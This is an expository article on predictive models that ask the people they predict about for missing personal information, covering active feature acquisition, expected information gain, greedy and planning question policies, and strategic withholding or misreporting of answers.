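# Predictive models that ask people for missing information: accuracy, agency and risks

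## When a model asks the person it is predicting about

Hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use predictive models to estimate whether a patient will have a heart attack, a borrower will repay or a child is in danger. Such a model works from inputs that its developers chose in advance, usually because they predict well across a large population. It often lacks facts that matter a great deal for a particular person and that the person could state in a few words. Developers can build a model to ask for them. Choosing which missing inputs are worth obtaining in each case is a problem that machine-learning researchers call active feature acquisition. The problem takes an unusual form when the missing input is something known by a person who may care how the prediction turns out.

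*Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions* (Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) illustrates the problem with two invented cases. In one, a transgender man who takes testosterone comes into an emergency room, and a model flags him as at risk of a future cardiac event, largely because his haemoglobin is high for a woman and his medical record lists him as female. The model has only the laboratory values and demographic data that the emergency room collected, and his full record is in another healthcare system. He has not told the doctors about the testosterone because he does not know that it can raise haemoglobin. Lage and colleagues propose that the high haemoglobin should prompt the model to ask him whether he takes testosterone and then revise its prediction.

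In the other case, a model has flagged a family to child protective services, mostly because the child has aggressive outbursts. The outbursts come from disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, and the family has no access to the psychiatric care the child needs. The model's data doesn't include the diagnosis. If the family protested, officials might not believe them, since any family would want to keep its child at home. If asked about a diagnosis, the family could reply with a document.

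The patient and the family are prediction subjects, the people a prediction is about. Here they also answer the questions. The haemoglobin value and the outbursts are recorded inputs, which the model already has from a file, a form or a sensor. The testosterone and the diagnosis are personal inputs, which the model lacks and the subject can supply. Elicitation means getting personal inputs by asking the subject at the time of the prediction.

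Lage and colleagues favour asking each person over adding the same questions to everybody's form, because the relevant facts differ from one person to the next (sleep for one depressed patient, friends for another, transport for a third). Some evidence supports this. Using data from a long-running American study of families, hundreds of researchers tried to predict teenagers' school grades at 15 from 12,942 inputs recorded up to age nine. The best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, then interviewed 40 of the families. They found facts that seemed important in single cases, but no short list of extra inputs that would have helped much overall. One girl, Lola, had an elderly neighbour who looked after her before school and grandparents whose address got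 her into a better school; her grade average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. The interviews also showed that asking can't reveal everything. A boy named Charles did far worse than predicted because, in the term that counted, he attended his online school from the basement and played video games, which nobody could have learned by asking him at nine.

### The steps

A system that asks for missing information has to notice a gap, choose a question, ask it, interpret the answer, update the prediction and decide when to stop. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a clear example, although a simulated clinician answers the questions instead of a patient. The system calculates standard emergency-medicine scores from a doctor's note. On one of these, the HEART score for chest pain, a total of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high. A language model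 reads the note and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code then computes every total that is still possible. Suppose the note supports 2 points but omits troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and the system asks about troponin. If the note supported 0 points, the total could not exceed 2 and the system would ask nothing. The code recomputes the range after each answer, and the system stops when only one risk category is possible or when no further question can determine the category.

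A common convention treats whatever a patient's note leaves out as normal. On 1,200 synthetic cases, that convention put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1 percent when the system kept "unknown" apart from "absent". Asking only questions that could change the result also cut the number of questions from 1.78 per case to 0.92, at the same accuracy. The missing fact is harder to detect in the emergency-room patient's record, which has no blank field. The system has to suspect that a fact is missing because his recorded sex and haemoglobin value fit badly together. Since many such facts could be missing and patients have limited patience, Lage and colleagues allow only a handful of questions and pick those expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most.

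A model can also misinterpret the answer. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 medical exam cases and had a language model retell each one in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices while keeping the original facts. Twelve open models, all fairly small, made 26 percent more errors on the patients' versions. In one case, the clinical text reports no hallucinations, while the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when given the clinical text, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, when given the patient's words. The patients' versions were also longer and often contained extra details, so the voice may not be the only cause. Having the same model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical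 note halved the gap.

An answer can be false even if the model interprets it correctly. Han, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Aegis*, describe a prototype that asks people about their lung cancer risk factors and uses a language model to check that each reply is relevant and not empty. They acknowledge that this check cannot determine whether someone remembers an exposure accurately or is being truthful. They also have not tested whether the prototype's follow-up questions collect more complete information than a fixed questionnaire would.

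A model can use a person's answer to update its prediction only if it already contains some relation between the answer and the outcome. Lage and colleagues assume such a model and list obtaining it as a separate technical challenge, because somebody must collect the personal input from many people before the model can use it for one. Their own example shows how hard this can be. In *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals*, Cheung, Lim and colleagues (2020) discuss a 28-year-old on testosterone. The laboratory had flagged the patient's haemoglobin of 168 grams per litre as high. That value is above the female range of 115 to 155 but within the male range of 120 to 170, which they recommend for people taking masculinising hormones. The patient's answer would therefore explain the flagged result.

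If a transgender man told a cardiovascular risk model that he takes testosterone, his answer would not necessarily lower his predicted risk. In a Dutch cohort study, *Transgender persons receiving gender-affirming hormone therapy*, testosterone use in transgender men was associated with a substantially higher risk of heart attack. A meta-analysis cited in *Tailoring cardiovascular risk prediction to females* found no such association. According to *Changes in cardiometabolic risk factors in transmasculine individuals*, nobody appears to have validated any cardiovascular risk score in transgender people. The question about testosterone is still a good one, but it is unclear whether any existing model could use the answer correctly.

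The stopping rule has to account for people who cannot answer. When Vera Zúñiga made the simulated clinician unable to answer 10% of the questions and wrong on another 5%, every policy that asked questions lost 12 to 16 points of accuracy. Most of the loss came from cases where the clinician answered "don't know" to the one decisive question and the system did not name a category.

### Explaining the prediction, or combining forecasts

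The more familiar way to give people some influence over a prediction is to explain it to them. One kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant earned $5,000 more. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, grant that laypeople find such statements intuitive, but object that the person must still detect the error and that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data or the computation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further. They consider explanations that clash with a sound intuition, for example by implying that a larger loan request would have improved the applicant's chances. They prove that such a clash shows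 at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case, which is no reason to overturn the decision in that case.

An explanation of the risk estimate would point the emergency-room patient to his haemoglobin. To use it, he would have to know that testosterone raises haemoglobin and then work out how far the estimate should move, which requires knowledge of both medicine and the model. With elicitation, he only needs to know that he takes testosterone.

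Both groups of critics propose something closer to an exchange. Huang and Grote would let people try out a limited number of altered inputs on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues would allow this too, and would also let people submit facts that the model doesn't use. But the model has no input for such a fact, so the person has to argue why it should change the result. In a system that asks for information, the developers have already provided inputs for the facts they thought of and worked out why those facts should affect the result.

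Another approach combines the person's own forecast with the model's, either by averaging the two or by using whichever is more likely to be right. This works when the person forecasts well, as an experienced doctor might, but a patient would find it hard to estimate a cardiac risk unaided.

Lage and colleagues use a small example to show that combining a model's forecast with a person's can fail even when both forecasts are as good as they can be. Each case has two inputs, *x*, which the model has, and *y*, which the person has, and the true dividing line between the two classes is *y* = *x*. The best rule from *x* alone puts the boundary at *x* = 0, and the best rule from *y* alone puts it at *y* = 0. Both rules misclassify the same two points. Suppose that the positive cases lie above the line *y* = *x*. A case with *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 lies below the line, so it is negative, but both rules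 classify it as positive because both inputs are above zero. Joining the rules with "and" or "or" still gives a positive result, and so does any weighted average, unless one weight is negative, which would mean treating one of the forecasters as reliably wrong. A model that has both inputs can compare them and classify every point correctly.

The example was constructed to make its point, and in many real problems an average would do nearly as well. Freiesleben and colleagues give a more general argument for supplying inputs. They show that if a model makes the best possible use of its inputs and both kinds of mistake count equally, an additional input cannot raise the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models do not use their inputs that well. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined six clinical prediction tasks with models that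 used personal attributes such as age, sex or HIV status. In five of them, a standard model of this kind gave at least one group worse predictions than a model without the attributes, so members of those groups would have been worse off for answering the questions.

### Wanting an accurate prediction, or a favourable one

The argument so far has assumed that the subject wants the model to be right, which is often but not always true. A patient deciding whether to worry about chest pain gains nothing from a falsely reassuring estimate, but a loan applicant would prefer a mistaken approval to a correct refusal. They differ in their stake, which is what the subject gains or loses from the prediction apart from its accuracy.

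In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) distinguish predictions made *for* users, such as search results and recommendations, from predictions made *about* them, as in lending and hiring. When a prediction is made for the user, accuracy benefits both the system and the user, and the user's private knowledge can help both. When it is made about the user, they can use that knowledge to adjust the inputs strategically.

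Even within medicine, some people want an accurate prediction and others don't. Joren and colleagues point to predictions of organ failure for a transplant, where some patients may prefer an inaccurate result. In the two invented cases, the man in the emergency room wants to know his risk, while the family wants the flag removed whether or not it is right. That is why the family's case needs a document and the man's does not. Evidence that people answer a health questionnaire honestly is therefore weak evidence about how honestly they would answer a lender.

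### What agency means here

Lage and colleagues hope that their approach will help people "retain agency over predictions made *about* them". Agency here covers three separate powers: to supply a fact, to decline to supply one, and to know how an answer will affect the prediction. A system can give people one of these without the others. People filling in a compulsory application form, for example, can supply facts, but they can't refuse to, and they don't know how each answer affects the result.

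Joren and colleagues designed their models around the other two powers. Before a person answers, the system shows how much the answer should improve accuracy for people like them, and it omits questions that would not help. People who decline should get predictions that are, on average, at least as accurate as a model that never used the information would give. In a model of deaths in intensive care, for example, HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over would see that giving their age should reduce error by an estimated 21.5 percent. For younger HIV-positive patients the estimated gain was zero, so the system drops the question. The tests used stored records, so they did not measure whether real patients would understand such figures or act on them.

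Another problem with the third power, knowing what an answer will do, is that it can make predictions less accurate when people have a stake in the result. A loan applicant cares mainly about which way their own prediction will move, and they can't learn that from a figure for expected accuracy. A lender could disclose it, but an applicant who knows which answer raises the score also knows which lie would raise it.

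Asking can go wrong in four main ways. People may give false answers, on purpose or by mistake. They may leave out an important fact because they don't know it is relevant. They may feel pressed to reveal sensitive information, such as a hormone treatment or a child's psychiatric diagnosis, because refusing looks suspicious or means losing a service. Finally, a question may change what it is meant to measure. For example, asking a patient about low mood might make the mood worse.

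## How a model chooses its next question

A system that can ask only a handful of questions needs a rule for choosing them. Research on such rules is called active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) identifies two precursors, medical expert systems and decision trees from around 1990 that took the cost of each test into account. A decision tree is still a good illustration of how the rules work, because each answer determines the next question. Two patients may therefore share only the first question.

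In the standard version of the problem, developers train a predictor that can work from any subset of its inputs, and many of them leave it unchanged from then on. Every input has a cost, which may stand for money, time or discomfort. A second component, the policy, takes the inputs available so far and either requests one more or stops, at which point the predictor gives its final answer. Developers look for the policy that makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

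prediction error + *α* × total cost of the questions asked

The number *α* sets how much a question must improve accuracy to be worth asking. Developers can also set a budget, *B*, that limits the questions each person is asked.

Most researchers use only one of these two controls. Under a hard budget, everybody gets the same allowance, such as the handful of questions that Lage and colleagues permit. Under a soft budget, only the price *α* limits the questions, so the system asks few in easy cases and many in difficult ones. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, prove that the best soft-budget policy is at least as accurate as the best hard-budget policy with the same average cost. When the inputs are personal, though, the extra questions fall on particular people, so someone with a sparse medical record might have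 to answer fifteen while somebody else answers none.

The predictor also has to work without the inputs that the system never asks about. Lage and colleagues estimate how likely each possible set of missing answers is, draw 5,000 sets at random, run the predictor on each and average the results. Other developers hide inputs at random during training, so that the predictor learns to produce roughly this average directly.

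### Expected information gain

The most common way to choose a question is to estimate how much its answer would reduce the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, a quantity in bits. For an event with probability *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50 percent and 0 when *p* is 0 or 100 percent. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking, minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

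expected information gain = *H*(now) − Σ [probability of the answer × *H*(after that answer)]

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a patient's records give a 30 percent risk of some illness, which is 0.881 bits of uncertainty. The system can ask either of two questions. Of patients like this one, 40 percent would answer yes to question A, and their risk is 5 percent. The other 60 percent have a risk of 46.7 percent. Question B splits the same patients into two equal halves, with risks of 35 and 25 percent. (The 30 percent is itself an average over unasked inputs, since 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 46.7 = 30.)

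| Question | Answer | Share of patients | Risk after the answer | Entropy after the answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 40% | 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.169 bits |
| A | no | 60% | 46.7% | 0.997 bits | |
| B | yes | 50% | 35% | 0.934 bits | 0.009 bits |
| B | no | 50% | 25% | 0.811 bits | |

Question A is almost twenty times as informative as question B on average, but no individual patient's answer provides exactly that average gain. Most patients answer no to A, which leaves the model less certain than before because its estimate moves to 46.7 percent, close to even odds. The gain comes from the minority who answer yes.

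A doctor cannot tell from the number of bits whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the hospital treats everybody whose risk is above 20 percent. With no questions, it treats all these patients. Question B has no benefit, because either answer leaves the patient above the threshold, at 35 or 25 percent. A yes to question A takes the patient below it. A threshold of 20 percent makes sense if failing to treat a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Out of 100 patients, A spares 40 the treatment, of whom 38 did not need it and 2 did. The benefit is therefore 38 − (2 × 4), equivalent to avoiding 30 needless treatments. If the hospital moved its threshold to 33 percent, B would become useful even though its information gain would still be 0.009 bits, because the half of patients at 35 percent would get a treatment that they would otherwise miss.

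Vera Zúñiga's system for emergency-medicine scores followed this logic when it asked only about findings that could move a patient into another risk category. The general formula can accommodate it too because, as Aronsson and colleagues point out, developers can define prediction error so that some mistakes count more than others. But a system that considers only whether the next answer would change the decision can stop too early. A patient who is at 25 percent after answering B might fall below 20 percent after one more question of the same kind, yet each question would seem worthless on its own.

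Now suppose that a quarter of the patients whose true answer to A is yes say no instead, and that their risk is 5 percent, like that of the patients who say yes. Of 100 patients, 30 now say yes and 70 say no. Those 70 include 60 people at 46.7 percent and 10 at 5 percent, so their average risk is 40.7 percent. The expected information gain drops from 0.169 bits to about 0.113, and the benefit to the hospital from 30 to 22.5. The model scores the ten misreporters at about 41 percent instead of 5, and they receive a treatment that hardly any of them needs. Because of their answers, the model also scores the 60 people who truthfully said no about six points too low.

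These figures assume that the developers trained the model on data with the same share of false answers. If they had trained it on truthful answers, it would score the misreporters at 46.7 percent and still calculate a gain of 0.169 bits, so the formula would not reveal the problem. The example also assumes that false answers are spread evenly among people with the same risk, which is unlikely when people misreport on purpose to get a better result.

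### Looking one question ahead, or several

A greedy policy picks the question with the highest expected information gain, or the highest gain per unit of cost, then recalculates after each answer before picking the next one. It doesn't consider how an answer might make later questions more useful. If answers always had diminishing returns, meaning that learning a fact is never worth more later than it would have been earlier, a greedy policy would be sure to achieve at least 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of the value of the best possible policy. Aronsson and colleagues explain that reductions in entropy do not generally have diminishing returns, so the guarantee does not apply.

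A greedy policy's typical failure is to skip a question that is useful only because of the one that follows. Suppose a clinic wants to predict missed appointments, and patients who drive miss as many as those who don't. Among drivers, attendance depends on whether the car is reliable, and among everyone else, it depends on whether there is a direct bus. Asking whether the patient drives has an expected information gain of zero, so a greedy policy asks about the car or the bus first and often picks the wrong one.

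A policy that plans ahead would start with driving. It values each situation by comparing the error from stopping now with the cost of one more question plus the average value of the situation that the answer would lead to:

*V*(now) = the smaller of: error if the system stops, and the lowest, over all questions, of [*α* × cost + average *V*(after the answer)]

*V* appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation has to cover every sequence of questions and answers. With 20 yes-or-no questions, each either unasked, answered yes or answered no, there are 3²⁰ possible situations, or about 3.5 billion. Exact planning is feasible only for small problems, so researchers approximate it.

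One approximation plans as if later questions could not depend on earlier answers. It looks for the set of remaining questions that would be most informative together, asks one of them, and then searches again. Such a set would include the car and bus questions, and might include the question about driving. Another approximation is to train a neural network on old cases to learn a policy for choosing questions. Since the training records contain every answer, the developers can replay an interview thousands of times, hiding the inputs, revealing them one at a time and checking how good the final prediction is.

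*BRiG-AFA* (Feng, Li and Li, 2026) works backwards from the last question. It first trains a network to estimate the final error when only one question remains. It then trains another for two remaining questions, using the first network's estimates for the last step, and continues up to the full budget of questions. Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries sequences of questions and receives a reward only after the final prediction. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani instead make the choice of question fractional during training, so that they can calculate directly how a small change in the policy at any step would affect the final error.

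Under the formula for *V*, the system stops when no question is worth asking. That rule is less reliable when the policy looks only one question ahead, as the missed-appointments example shows, so many developers use a simple threshold. The system then stops once the entropy is low enough or no remaining question has an expected gain above some minimum. Educational testers have long used a version tied to a decision. An adaptive mastery test stops when the range of plausible scores lies entirely above or below the pass mark.

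A good stopping rule can spare people many questions. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that infers people's values from a few survey answers in order to predict their other answers. In a test on 848 people's stored responses to the World Values Survey, the system stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved 93.5 percent of the improvement that the whole questionnaire would have given. Survey answers about values overlap heavily, which makes this an easy case for a short interview. Whether a patient takes testosterone is much harder to infer from other answers.

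### Recipes and birds

Lage and colleagues tested a greedy version of their proposal on two public, non-medical datasets. The first task was to use a recipe's ingredients to identify its cuisine from 20 options. They treated the 33 ingredients with one-word names as recorded inputs and the 87 with longer names as personal inputs that the model had to ask for. The second task was to identify which of 36 types of bird appeared in a photograph, using descriptions that online workers had supplied earlier. Here they treated the 123 colour attributes as personal inputs and the 48 other attributes as recorded inputs.

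The method chose up to ten questions for each case by their expected reduction in entropy. To keep the calculation manageable, it ignored any connection between the personal inputs. For example, an answer that a recipe contains soy sauce did not change the estimate of whether it contains sesame oil. A variant of the method ran the question policy over the training cases and then retrained the predictor on only the answers that the policy had requested, because a predictor trained on complete records can do badly when most of a record is blank.

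Performance was measured with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Using every input instead of only the recorded ones raised the score by 0.18 for recipes and 0.26 for birds. Asking ten questions, chosen with the retrained variant, produced at least half of that gain in both datasets, although the questions covered only 12 percent of the personal inputs for recipes and 8 percent for birds.

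This could be true of any ten good questions, so the more important comparison is between questions chosen for each case and a fixed list of ten used for every case. For recipes, individual questions did better from the second question on, and after ten they scored 0.30 against 0.26 for the fixed list. For birds, the two methods did equally well for the first six questions, after which individual questions did slightly better. In another test on birds, the model started with the six best shared questions as recorded inputs and could ask ten more. By the sixth of these, individual questions scored 0.69 against 0.65 for shared ones. A sensible design might therefore begin with a short common form and then ask individual questions.

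The advantage also depended on the retraining step. Without it, individually chosen questions for birds did worse than the fixed list for the first six questions and about the same after that. Some of the choices were easy to understand. For example, a recipe with cucumber tended to prompt a question about rice vinegar, and one with turmeric a question about garam masala.

The answers in these experiments came from columns in a table, where they were always available, rather than from people who might have had reasons to withhold them. The lack of people matters most for the third comparison, which was meant to show whether an algorithm picks better questions than people would pick for themselves. Two simple algorithms stood in for the people. One selected inputs that separate the most likely classes, and the other selected inputs whose values were hardest to guess from the records. Both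 did clearly worse than the entropy method.

That result is weak evidence about people, because they would choose differently. Both stand-ins picked inputs without knowing their values, whereas a patient who volunteers a fact already knows it and may well know that it is unusual. The patient could also be much worse at choosing than either algorithm, like the man in the emergency room who doesn't know that testosterone affects haemoglobin.

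### Greedy policies against more elaborate ones

Papers that introduce a new policy usually report that it beats older ones, but the comparisons are often unfair. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AFABench* that nearly all earlier work breaks at least one condition for a fair test, most often by comparing soft-budget methods with hard-budget ones. A soft-budget method may do better only because it can ask more questions in difficult cases. Their benchmark covers eleven datasets and ten methods. They tested the two kinds of budget separately and gave every method the same predictor, so that differences in results would come from the choice of inputs.

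Greedy methods were often among the best. A method that plans ahead by searching for informative sets did clearly better on some datasets, including one of patients in a clinical trial and one of clothing images. Reinforcement learning can in principle find the best policy, but its results varied a lot between runs and were generally worse than those of the simpler planning method.

Schütz and colleagues also built an artificial dataset on which greedy choice is bound to fail. As in the missed-appointments example, one input shows which block of other inputs is relevant but doesn't help predict the outcome on its own. With one block, a greedy policy needs an average of 2.44 inputs to determine the answer, and the best policy needs 2.25. With three blocks the figures are 5.69 and 3.25, and with five blocks they are 8.94 and 3.25. Even on this dataset, only one of the reinforcement-learning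 methods regularly learned to request the key input, and it didn't always do so first. The set-searching method did well without ever requesting it first.

Work from 2026 has made planning more dependable but has not changed the overall findings much. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani tested their policy against seven others on 12 datasets. It outperformed greedy methods where the value of an input depended on later ones, and it was competitive elsewhere. Feng and colleagues compared their policy with a one-step version that used the same predictor, so the difference measures the effect of planning alone. On clothing images with 20 available pixels, planning raised accuracy from 39.6 to 49.8 percent after four pixels. After 16 pixels the difference had nearly disappeared, since both versions had seen most of the available pixels. On a physics dataset, planning made accuracy slightly worse with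 two or four inputs and slightly better with eight or sixteen. The one-step policy is also a weak baseline on the clothing images, where its average accuracy was 52.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for choosing pixels at random.

The case for planning is therefore strongest when a system can ask people only a few questions and some of them serve mainly to guide the choice of later ones. Both conditions are plausible in a clinical interview, where a doctor may begin by asking where it hurts. But most of these datasets consist of pixels, particle measurements or laboratory values, and it isn't known how often personal inputs behave like the key input in the artificial dataset.

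Choosing inputs case by case was sometimes unnecessary. In the hard-budget tests of AFABench, a method that requests the same inputs for everyone was among the best on three datasets about people, which covered diabetes diagnosis, deaths in intensive care, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. On the clinical-trial dataset, which is also about people, choosing inputs for each person was substantially better. Lage and colleagues' argument that the relevant facts differ from person to person may therefore be right for only some predictions. Developers can find out whether it applies to theirs by testing a fixed list first.

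Tests on stored survey answers gave similarly mixed results. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) predicts how real survey respondents answered from a set of profiles, called personas. A language model estimates each persona's likely answers to each question. Greedy choice did best when the system could ask only a few questions, but lists fixed in advance could overtake it when more questions were allowed. Language models can also write the questions, which removes the need for a prewritten list but makes the expected gain harder to calculate.

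### Showing the prediction while asking

All of these systems give the person a prediction only at the end. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (Early, Mankoff and Fienberg, 2016) proposes giving a provisional prediction after every answer, with a range that shows its uncertainty. People can then stop whenever the estimate is good enough for them. The paper's example is a service that predicts a home's energy use for prospective tenants.

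The service starts with facts from the rental listing, such as the number of bedrooms and the city. For everything else, it fills in provisional values from the 100 most similar homes in a national survey. For each unanswered question, it then calculates how wide the range around the estimate would be, on average, once the tenant had answered. It adds a penalty for the effort of answering and asks the question with the lowest total. The penalty is small for preferred indoor temperature, which the tenant gives once for every home, but large for the number of windows, because the tenant may have to visit the home.

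Early and colleagues tested the method on survey records from 2,470 homes in one American climate zone, revealing each stored answer when the program asked for it. With 21 percent of the questions, which made up 26 percent of the total answering effort, its predictions were about as accurate as those from two fixed question orders and had narrower ranges. They also found that no single order was best for all homes.

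The differences were small, however. Summed over the whole sequence of questions, the method's range was 42.44, compared with 42.46 and 42.47 for the fixed orders and 42.53 for a random one. Its summed error was 12.53, a little worse than the 11.85 and 11.45 of the fixed orders. An idealised version knew the true answers in advance and always picked the question that would narrow the range most. It produced the narrowest ranges, but without the penalty for effort it also produced the largest errors of any method, 14.62 against 13.18 for random questions. The range depends partly on how typical a home looks, so an answer can narrow it without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

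Any system that chooses questions by uncertainty, whether measured in bits or in kilowatt-hours, can become more confident and stay wrong. If it also displays its confidence after each answer, people may stop answering too soon. Early and colleagues hypothesise that provisional estimates would encourage people to continue, and that people would stop once the range was narrow or stable, but they had not tested the process with users.

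Provisional predictions give people more of one kind of agency, because they can see how each answer changed the result. A tenant who wants a realistic estimate of their energy bill has no reason to abuse this, but a loan applicant might give false answers to get a better result.

### What changes when the inputs come from people

Early and colleagues state that their method assumes users can answer each question and that their answers are accurate. Most work on active feature acquisition makes the same assumptions but doesn't need to state them, because a pixel is always available when the program requests it. For people who can't answer, Early and colleagues provide a "don't know" button, which makes the system drop the question and pick another. This wastes a question and a little of the user's patience, and it doesn't help when the missing answer was the decisive one, as happened in Vera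 Zúñiga's tests.

A policy can account for possible non-response before it chooses a question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts each question's expected information gain for the probability that the person will respond. In the worked example, if half the patients declined to answer A, multiplying its expected gain by the response probability would leave about 0.084 bits. A would remain the better choice unless fewer than about one patient in twenty was willing to answer it. This calculation treats a refusal as uninformative, but if the patients who decline are mostly those who would have said yes, refusing reveals a good deal about their risk. A model could then learn to use refusals for or against people who thought they had disclosed nothing.

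Missing answers are also a problem in the training data, because the standard methods learn from complete records. Hospital files contain only the tests somebody ordered and the facts somebody wrote down. If each of 20 inputs is missing half the time, independently of the others, about one record in a million is complete. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the gaps are completely random, the value of a single question comes out the same as with full data, but the value of a sequence of questions can come out lower. A developer with incomplete records therefore has less reason to expect that planning a sequence of questions will help.

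The gaps in real records are rarely random. *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a model can still learn from such records. Every input must have some chance of appearing in the record, whatever else the record contains. Whether it appears may depend on other recorded facts but not on its own value. Measuring it must not affect the outcome. The paper's single model, trained in advance on a wide variety of tasks, picked better inputs than models built for one task, especially when there were few examples and many gaps.

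Personal inputs are likely to break the condition about an input's own value. A doctor may mention testosterone in one patient's notes because the patient takes it, but leave it out of other patients' notes. A model trained on such notes would have few examples of the answer "no" and could badly misestimate how useful the question is. The condition about outcomes can also fail if a question affects the person being asked.

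False answers weaken every policy for choosing questions. *LevelFirst* (2026) measured this for a program that sorts images into groups and asks its user up to ten questions about how to do so. A program played the user, and the researchers reversed a set share of the answers at random. Each additional 10 percent of wrong answers lowered agreement with the correct grouping by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, whichever strategy chose the questions. With 20 percent wrong, asking still helped on average, but 15 of the 20 image collections that called for fine distinctions were grouped worse than if the program had asked nothing. Sorting images is very different from predicting heart attacks, and random reversals are the mildest form of false answer, but the experiment does show that a system can choose its questions well and still get worse results by relying on the answers.

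The remaining assumption is that a question has the same cost for everyone. Many methods go further and give all questions the same cost. Early and colleagues distinguish free, low-cost and high-cost questions, and Aronsson and colleagues mention recent work in which costs vary at random. But the cost can also depend on the answer. Asking a man in an emergency room whether he takes testosterone does him almost no harm if the answer is no. If he is transgender and others can hear, a truthful yes may do him a great deal of harm. The policy selects the question for patients whose records suggest that the answer is yes, so a cost averaged over all patients will be too low for the patients it asks.

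How much people mind answering a question also depends on what the answer is for. In *Measure Less, Know More*, Jain, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) train a policy to request inputs before anyone has decided what to predict. They train it to reproduce the internal summary a large model would form from all the inputs, on the grounds that such a summary is useful for many tasks. This saves work with the images and biological measurements in their experiments. But a system that questioned patients this way could not tell them what it would use their answers to predict.

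## Theory of answers from people with a stake in the result

A lender that asks applicants about their income can demand a payslip, but it can't check whether they expect to keep their job next year. Applicants who want a loan can withhold either kind of answer, but they can lie without being caught only when the lender can't check.

Whether a fact can be checked may depend on how it is supplied. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a loan applicant who claims to earn $100,000 and lets the lender query the employer's computer, which confirms the salary. The figure would be uncheckable if the applicant only typed it into a chat window.

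Answers that can't be checked are useless when everyone wants the same result and nothing deters them from lying. If saying yes raised an applicant's chances of getting a loan, everyone would say yes and the lender would learn nothing. A patient who wants an accurate estimate has no motive to lie. Many cases fall in between, because a bad conscience or the threat of prosecution deters some people from lying. Theory doesn't establish how strong these deterrents are, so measured rates of false answers matter.

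Strategic classification is the study of prediction when people adjust their inputs to get a better result. Researchers in this field often represent the possible adjustments as a graph. Each point is a set of inputs, and arrows lead from a person's true inputs to every set that the person could present instead. If people can only withhold answers, each arrow leads to the same set with some answers removed. If they can also lie, arrows also connect sets that give different answers to the same question.

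In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) use such a graph to examine whether secrecy helps the decision-maker. In their model, people arrive one after another and the decision-maker learns from its mistakes. If people know the current rule, those who cannot pass leave their inputs unchanged, so the decision-maker sees their true inputs. If they have to guess the rule from past rules, they may alter their inputs and still fail, and the decision-maker can't tell what their true inputs were. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by the number of different true inputs that people could disguise as the same input.

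Revealing everything is not always best either. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an unqualified person who fakes an input loses three quarters as much as they would gain from acceptance. They will fake it if they know the fake will work, but not if they think it has only an even chance, because the expected gain is then smaller than the loss. Partial disclosure can therefore produce the most accurate decisions, if it gives qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough to cheat. Both papers assume that people calculate their best response correctly, which real applicants may not do.

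### Making silence unprofitable

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies answers that can be checked, starting with American college admissions. Most colleges require a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and send only the better score. This works only because the college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took one test. If everybody had both scores, the college could reject any application that was missing one.

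In the model, people may delete any of their inputs but can't change them, and everyone prefers acceptance (1) to rejection (0). A classifier *f* is truthful if

*f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*′ is *x* with some inputs deleted.

Under such a rule, people never gain by deleting an input. The name is a little too strong, because the property gives people a reason to disclose everything they have but doesn't stop them from lying about inputs nobody can check.

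Suppose each test score is either high or low and, based on past records, a college would accept people with a high ACT score and no SAT score but reject people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. The second group could get in by hiding their SAT scores, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. In the paper's example, rejecting both causes fewer errors. The college therefore turns away people who did well on the ACT and never took the SAT, because others could hide a low SAT score.

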